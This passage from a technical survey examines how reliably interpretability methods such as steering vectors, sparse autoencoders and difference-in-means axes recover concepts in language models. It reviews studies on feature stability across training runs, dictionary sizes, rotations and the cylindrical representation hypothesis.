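The steering vectors may be at fault. If the texts that express a concept also use more bullet points, a difference in means will also represent bullet points. The swaps with Anthropic's Jacobian lens also suggested this, since a small part of each difference in means produced most of the effect on the answer. An optimised vector is even less likely to match a feature, because training rewards anything that raises the probability of the desired text.

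The SAE is a doubtful standard for comparison, however. In AxBench, the feature with the matching label detected its concept with an AUROC of only 0.70, so the label probably picked out the wrong feature for many concepts. A concept may also be split among dozens of features, none of which ranks in the top 20. The random baselines for SAEs also showed that a feature can have an accurate label even when its decoder direction is unrelated to the concept.

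The decomposition can fail even with perfect labels, because encoders are trained on whole activations and a steering vector is a difference between activations. In the earlier toy dictionary, French lies along (1, 0), and the encoder sets any reading below 1.3 to zero. If a researcher finds exactly the right direction and gives it length 1, the reading is 1, so the encoder outputs zero for French. The encoder also outputs zero for features that are more active in the contrasting texts, which should have negative strengths in a difference.

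Shukla's result is good evidence that steering vectors and labelled SAE features are not interchangeable. It doesn't show which is closer to the model's own representation, and both could be far from it.

### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

A vector that steers well on average still fails on some inputs. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that this variation would remain even with a less noisy estimate of the right direction, because a model with more concepts than dimensions cannot keep them all at right angles.

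In their account, r is the activation for a given input, and r_c is an activation from which the model would give a fluent answer that expresses the target concept. The ideal push is the difference v = r_c − r, which varies from input to input. They assume that v is a sum of contributions from the target concept and many others. Each contribution has a part parallel to v and a part perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular parts must cancel because the contributions sum to v.

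For example, suppose v = (2, 0) is the sum of (1.5, 1) from the target concept and (0.5, −1) from everything else. A researcher who averages over many inputs will get a vector slightly off v's direction, such as (2, 0.5) or (2, −0.5). Both are 14 degrees from v, but the first is tilted towards the target concept's contribution and the second towards everything else, so the hypothesis predicts that the first will bring out the concept sooner.

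The line along v is the axis of the cylinder. The researchers summarise the variation perpendicular to this axis in a plane, and call the favourable range of angles in that plane a sensitive sector. The same v could have come from (0.5, −1) for the target and (1.5, 1) for the rest, but the favourable side would then be the opposite one. We therefore can't locate the sector from v alone, and the outcome for a single input remains unpredictable even when the average outcome can be predicted.

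To look for this structure, Gao and colleagues trained twenty steering vectors of different lengths for each input. They took the direction in which these vectors varied most as the axis and the next two directions as the plane, then measured how well the model produced the target text at points around the axis. On Gemma-2B, the three directions accounted for 95% of the variation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every training run began from a multiple of the same difference vector. All twenty starting points therefore lay on one line, which almost guaranteed a dominant axis.

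The control with random directions is more informative. The average loss varied by 0.51 around the fitted axis and by only 0.07 around a random one, so the angle matters, though much less than position along the axis, where the loss varied by 6.05. Any output that depends smoothly on the activation should also have a favourable side, even without special cylindrical geometry, because moving one way in the plane will help and moving the other way will hurt.

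Gao and colleagues then tested three predictions on 100 AxBench concepts, in Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B:

- Shrinking the part of a steering vector perpendicular to v should delay the concept but keep the text coherent for longer. It did both. But shrinking that part also shortens the vector. If the vector is 60 degrees from v, removing the perpendicular part halves its length, and a weaker push would have the same two effects under any theory.
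- Steerability should vary with the angle θ between the vector and v as sinᵐθ cosⁿθ. The correlation with this formula had a single clear peak, as predicted, though the researchers searched over the exponents to find it. Taken literally, the formula gives zero when the vector points exactly along v, which is where the theory says steering should be most dependable.
- Inputs with similar difference vectors should not need similar steering strengths, because their sectors may differ. The correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero. This fits the hypothesis, but noise in the judge's ratings of 32-token answers would also push a correlation towards zero.

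All three patterns recurred in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They show that a vector's average success is a poor guide to its effect on one input, which matters to anyone who relies on steering for safety. But they don't prove that a cylinder is the reason, and Heyman and Vandeputte's finding suggests a simpler possibility, that different inputs need steering at different tokens.

A stricter test would keep the vector's length and its angle to v fixed, and rotate only its perpendicular part around v. The researcher would find the favourable rotation angles for one wording of a prompt and use them to predict success for a paraphrase. The predictions should hold if the sectors depend on the input's meaning. If they fail, the sectors depend on the exact tokens or on the optimisation that found them.

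### A model with a known answer

An AUROC measures how well a direction separates texts with a concept from texts without it, but vocabulary alone is often enough to do this. An AxBench score measures whether steering with a direction brings a concept into an answer without degrading the answer, which many different vectors could do. Feature recovery measures how well two methods agree, but both may be wrong. Erasure comes closer to testing whether the model uses the concept, but it can also remove correlated properties.

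Researchers lack a model in which they already know a concept's direction, and training with anchored concepts could supply one. A developer would fix several concepts to chosen directions in a small language model, then delete each direction to check that the model depends on it and has no second copy of the concept. Other researchers, not told the directions, would then try to find them with antonym pairs, difference in means, probes, ReFT-r1 and an SAE.

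If difference in means came within a few degrees of the planted direction and still failed the feature-recovery test, the SAE would be the cause of the failure. If ReFT-r1 steered best with a direction different from the planted one, that would confirm that good steering is weak evidence about representation. Some planted concepts should overlap, such as danger and unpleasantness, because a method that finds isolated concepts may fail on overlapping ones. A planted concept may also be tidier than one a model develops by itself, so success on planted concepts would be necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method elsewhere.

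## Whether the same axes appear when they are derived again

Nobody has planted the concepts in an ordinary model, so researchers have no known answer to compare an axis with, but they can derive the axis again and see whether they get the same one. They can vary the anchors, a dictionary's initial random weights or size, or the model itself. If the axis changes when they alter something unrelated to how the model represents the concept, it at least partly reflects the procedure.

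### Other anchors for the same concept

Deriving an axis from new anchors usually changes its direction. Scherbakov and colleagues derived vectors from two generators' stories and found them roughly 30 degrees apart. Axes from single pairs of antonyms can differ by much more. The angle between two versions of an axis also sets a minimum error for the less accurate one, even when the model's own direction is unknown. If two axes for "danger" are 60 degrees apart, at least one must be 30 degrees or more from the model's own direction for danger.

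Photographs and captions of the same thing may also give different directions. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, studied models that place images and text in a shared space. They trained one SAE on images and another on captions, then looked for pairs of entries, one from each SAE, that tended to be active on a photograph and its caption. The cosine between the two entries was only 0.58 for baseball and 0.50 for policemen. Someone who anchored "baseball" with photographs would probably get a different axis from someone who used captions. Part of the difference may come from the SAEs, though, because two SAEs can differ even when trained on identical data.

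### Another training run

Computing a difference in means involves no randomness, so the same texts and model always give the same result. Training an SAE starts from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different dictionaries.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the same texts in the same order, changing only the starting weights, to measure how much the learned features differed. Since the numbering of features is arbitrary, they used an algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings matched it to the same feature and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

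In Pythia-160M, two dictionaries of 32,768 entries shared 42% of their entries. In Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's entries had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every entry had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). So some entries must reappear in most runs and others in almost none.

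*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* confirms this split with 96 runs on GPT-2. On average, an entry had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, but most entries reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The average is probably higher here partly because the dictionaries were smaller, with 16,384 entries, and the test was looser, comparing only decoder directions.

Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap fell when they used more entries or let more of them be active at once, and rose when they trained for longer. ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs had reported that over 90% of features were shared. Using the same random seed can also inflate the overlap. Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that they had used one seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, which may help explain why other researchers found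 good matches between the SAEs of neighbouring layers.

A feature with a good description may not appear again when the SAE is retrained. Features that appeared in more runs had better descriptions on average, but some that appeared in only one run had excellent ones. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The feature matched with it in the other run responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A developer who trained only the second SAE might conclude that the model had no feature for those citations.

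### Different directions in the same region

Two runs can produce dictionaries that have no matching directions but still describe the same part of the activation space. Suppose a concept varies within a plane. One run covers the plane with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another covers it with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. No direction from one run matches any from the other, since their cosines never exceed 0.5, but either set can rebuild every point in the plane.

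*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that in GPT-2, the unstable directions, those that rarely reappeared, were concentrated in a subspace that was similar from run to run. This subspace has an effective size of about 60% of the dimensions, so even two random subspaces of that size would overlap a good deal. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run did about as well on another run, with an F1 score of around 0.7. This is better evidence, and it suggests that the unstable directions do occupy a particular region.

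Unstable entries also have less effect on the model. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable entries did, even when four times as many were removed. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the unstable entries' descriptions and 11% of the stable ones', which suggests that many unstable entries respond to fragments of spelling. This is somewhat reassuring for research on broad concepts such as honesty, but the results are averages, and a rare feature that matters for safety could be among the unstable ones.

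### Making separate runs agree

One remedy is to combine several runs. In the GPT-2 experiments, researchers pooled the directions from separate SAEs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with the directions that had reappeared most often. After brief further training, this SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one, and its features were more stable.

Another approach is to penalise large weights. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on squared weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. Among the entries that remained in use, the share that three runs had in common rose from under 2% to about 35%. But only 1,699 of the 16,384 entries remained in use in the version they examined most closely, so the number of shared features rose much less than the share did, from at most about 330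 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 entries would learn largely the same features, but they did not test this.

They also report that steering succeeded in 13.0% of trials with the penalty and 6.3% without it. These figures cover only features for which a language model produced a valid description: all 300 sampled from the ordinary SAE, but only 185 of 300 from the penalised one. If we count the other 115 as failures, the penalised SAE's success rate falls to 8.0%.

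Some researchers train several SAEs in parallel with an objective that favors similar features. This may produce a more useful dictionary, but agreement between the SAEs is no longer independent evidence that the features belong to the model.

### Another dictionary size

A larger dictionary might only add detail to a smaller one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any dictionary size gives a canonical set of features, which they define as one that is unique (there is no alternative set), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature splits into smaller ones).

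One test of whether a smaller SAE is complete inserts entries from a larger SAE into it. If an inserted entry carries new information, the reconstruction should improve. If the smaller SAE already has that information, the reconstruction should get worse, because the same thing is added twice. Entries whose cosine similarity with every entry in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction.

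Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 entries and found that 657 entries in the larger one, or 43%, had no close match in the smaller one. One of these unmatched entries responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary also did especially badly on texts where this entry was active, so it had missed part of the information rather than just describing the phrase more coarsely.

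Larger dictionaries often have the opposite problem of combining several ideas in one entry. The second SAE that split "Einstein" into parts also split an entry for rugby into sports, Ireland and words starting with R, among others. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts are therefore informative but incomplete, since the second SAE explained only about 55% of the variation in the first one's directions.

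Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They remain unsure whether canonical features exist. Even someone who doesn't pick concepts in advance has to pick a dictionary size, which helps determine whether the dictionary has an entry for rugby or only for sport. A direction derived from contrasting texts doesn't depend on dictionary size, but whoever selects the texts makes a similar choice about how broad the concept should be.

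### Why rotation leaves anchored readings unchanged

Separately trained networks may differ largely by a rotation, as in Moschella and colleagues' experiments. In the simplest case, one model's activations are an exactly rotated copy of the other's, so h′ = Qh, where Q is the rotation. If m₊ and m₋ are the average activations on texts with and without the concept, the difference in means is v = m₊ − m₋ in the original model. In the rotated one it is

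v′ = Qm₊ − Qm₋ = Q(m₊ − m₋) = Qv

The direction turns with the space. Rotation preserves lengths and dot products, so the readings stay the same:

v′ · h′ = (Qv) · (Qh) = v · h

For example, suppose the two averages are (2, 1) and (0, 1). The difference is (2, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to length 1, and a text at (3, 4) has a reading of 3 along this direction. A rotation by 90 degrees sends (x, y) to (−y, x). The averages are now (−1, 2) and (−1, 0), the scaled difference is (0, 1), and the text is at (−4, 3), so its reading is still 3. A reading along the first coordinate axis would change from 3 to −4.

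Rotation is therefore a problem for axes that consist of a single coordinate, but not for axes that a researcher derives again from the same anchors. The same is true of antonym axes, because they are also differences between averages. Stretching, however, can change dot products even when the axes are derived again, so the choice of inner product matters.

Whether single neurons can be rotated without changing the model's output also depends on where they are. In the feed-forward part of a layer, the model applies a function such as ReLU to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change what the model computes. The residual stream has no such function, so a rotation there can leave the output unchanged.

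Researchers must derive the axis again in the new model rather than copy the old vector. In the example, the old direction (1, 0) gives the rotated text a reading of −4. The post *Features of SAEs are universal* describes the same problem in nine versions of Pythia-70M with different random seeds. In most layers, one model's SAE reconstructed another model's activations less accurately than guessing the average activation would. With a rotation fitted between the two models, the SAE explained 85–99% of the variance.

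These results come from one independent researcher and small models. The post reports average cosines above 0.9 between the decoder directions of different models' SAEs before any rotation, which is puzzling because the directions should match far less well if the models differed by a random rotation. The directions may have matched because the SAEs started from the same random directions and changed little during training. An exact rotation is also a best case, since models with different numbers of dimensions cannot be rotated copies of each other. Kim and Han's axes matched well among four model families but poorly in Gemma.

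### Partially canonical axes

Training may favour some coordinates over others, even though a rotation could leave the output unchanged. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the residual streams of 12 models from six families, including GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Mamba, which is not a transformer. The largest model had 3 billion parameters.

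They ran 627 sentences through each model and averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence. They matched each coordinate of one model to the coordinate of another model that correlated with it most strongly, positively or negatively. They chose these pairs using some of the sentences and measured the correlations on others. Then they rotated one model's activations by increasing amounts, up to a completely random rotation, and repeated the matching each time. Rotation preserves every distance between sentences, so the correlations should stay the same if the coordinates are arbitrary.

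With Pythia-160M as the reference, the average correlation fell from 0.27 for the original coordinates to 0.25 after a random rotation. The original coordinates did better in all 12 comparisons. Even a second copy of Pythia-160M, trained from a different seed, reached only 0.30.

de Varda and colleagues also matched the models' coordinates to brain scans of people reading the same sentences. Each target was now a voxel, a small volume of brain tissue, in regions that respond to language. Random rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. All 12 models showed a drop in both. The correlations are very low partly because the scans are noisy. The second experiment's result also became marginal when the researchers required positive correlations, which they attribute to the unusual activations of one GPT-2 model.

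Finally, they looked for coordinates that track properties people can name. They used made-up words with right and wrong endings, grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and phrases that put a thing in the right or wrong category, such as "caterpillars, and other gems". They also used people's ratings of 13,372 words for sensory qualities, such as how strongly one can see or smell the thing, and emotional ones, such as pleasantness. The table gives the average advantage of the original coordinates over random rotations, and the score after the best rotation the researchers found.

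| Property | Advantage over random rotation | Models with an advantage | Correlation after best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Categories | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

De Varda and colleagues call the original coordinates "partially canonical", meaning that they match these targets better than random ones but much worse than the best achievable rotation. This gap was large for the named properties and for other models, and smaller for the brain. When the researchers included all the language voxels, the original coordinates were about a third of the way from random to best in both experiments.

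A single rotation also worked for all the named properties at once, almost as well as a separate rotation for each. This is not very surprising, because the models have hundreds of coordinates and the tests covered only 23 properties and ratings. But it shows that the models encode these properties in a form that can be read by choosing better axes, even though the original coordinates mostly don't line up with the properties.

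The preference for the original coordinates seems to come mainly from training. In five sizes of Pythia, their advantage over random rotation was about 0.003 at the start of training, indistinguishable from zero, and about 0.014 at the end. One possible cause is Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately, so its updates depend on the choice of coordinates. A linear probe also concentrated its weights on fewer coordinates in the original system than in any random rotation. De Varda and colleagues suggest that this could reduce interference, but they did not test it.

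The effect is consistent but small. Correlations of 0.27 and 0.25 account for about 7% and 6% of the variance, so a single coordinate remains a poor guide to what another model represents. Still, the finding corrects the common assumption that the coordinates of the residual stream are completely arbitrary. It doesn't affect the difference-in-means method, which gives the same readings in either set of coordinates.

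### Neurons selected for a concept

Neuron-based methods can be more stable when a person chooses the concept first. In *ExpertLens*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) used a method from steering research to identify the neurons responsible for a given concept, such as "cat". They found that the resulting representations were stable across models and datasets. These also matched the way people organise concepts about as closely as people match each other, and more closely than word embeddings, sentence embeddings or SAE features did.

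This doesn't conflict with the rotation argument. Neuron 512 in one model has no particular connection to neuron 512 in another, but Fedzechkina and colleagues could search each model again for the neurons that go with "cat". The relations between concepts presumably stay the same, for example that "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "hammer". The person's concept plays the same role as the texts behind a difference in means, because the researcher can use it to know what to look for when the coordinates change.

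### Repeatable axes with the wrong name

Repeatability can rule out sampling noise or an unlucky training run as the source of an axis, but it cannot confirm that the axis is labelled correctly. Kim and Han's toxicity axis, for example, could reflect differences in style between the online comments and news items used to derive it, and deriving it again from the same texts would reproduce those differences.

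A sparse autoencoder feature could reappear in every run and still respond to something that usually accompanies the named concept, rather than to the concept itself. A high-scoring description doesn't rule this out, since descriptions can score well even for untrained models.

Disagreement between two derivations is stronger evidence than agreement. If two axes with the same label point in very different directions, at least one of them must be a poor match for any single direction the label could name. But the concept may occupy a plane or a larger subspace, in which case both axes could be partly right.

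Deriving an axis again is more informative when the researcher changes the part of the method most likely to be wrong. To check whether the toxicity axis measures style, the researcher could derive a new axis from toxic and harmless comments on the same forum, matched for topic and length. Repeating the original method with more comments and news items would help little. If the new axis nearly coincides with the original, the difference between comments and news contributed little to the original. If the two are far apart, the researcher can test both on toxic news quotations and friendly forum comments to see which varies with toxicity and which varies with the source.
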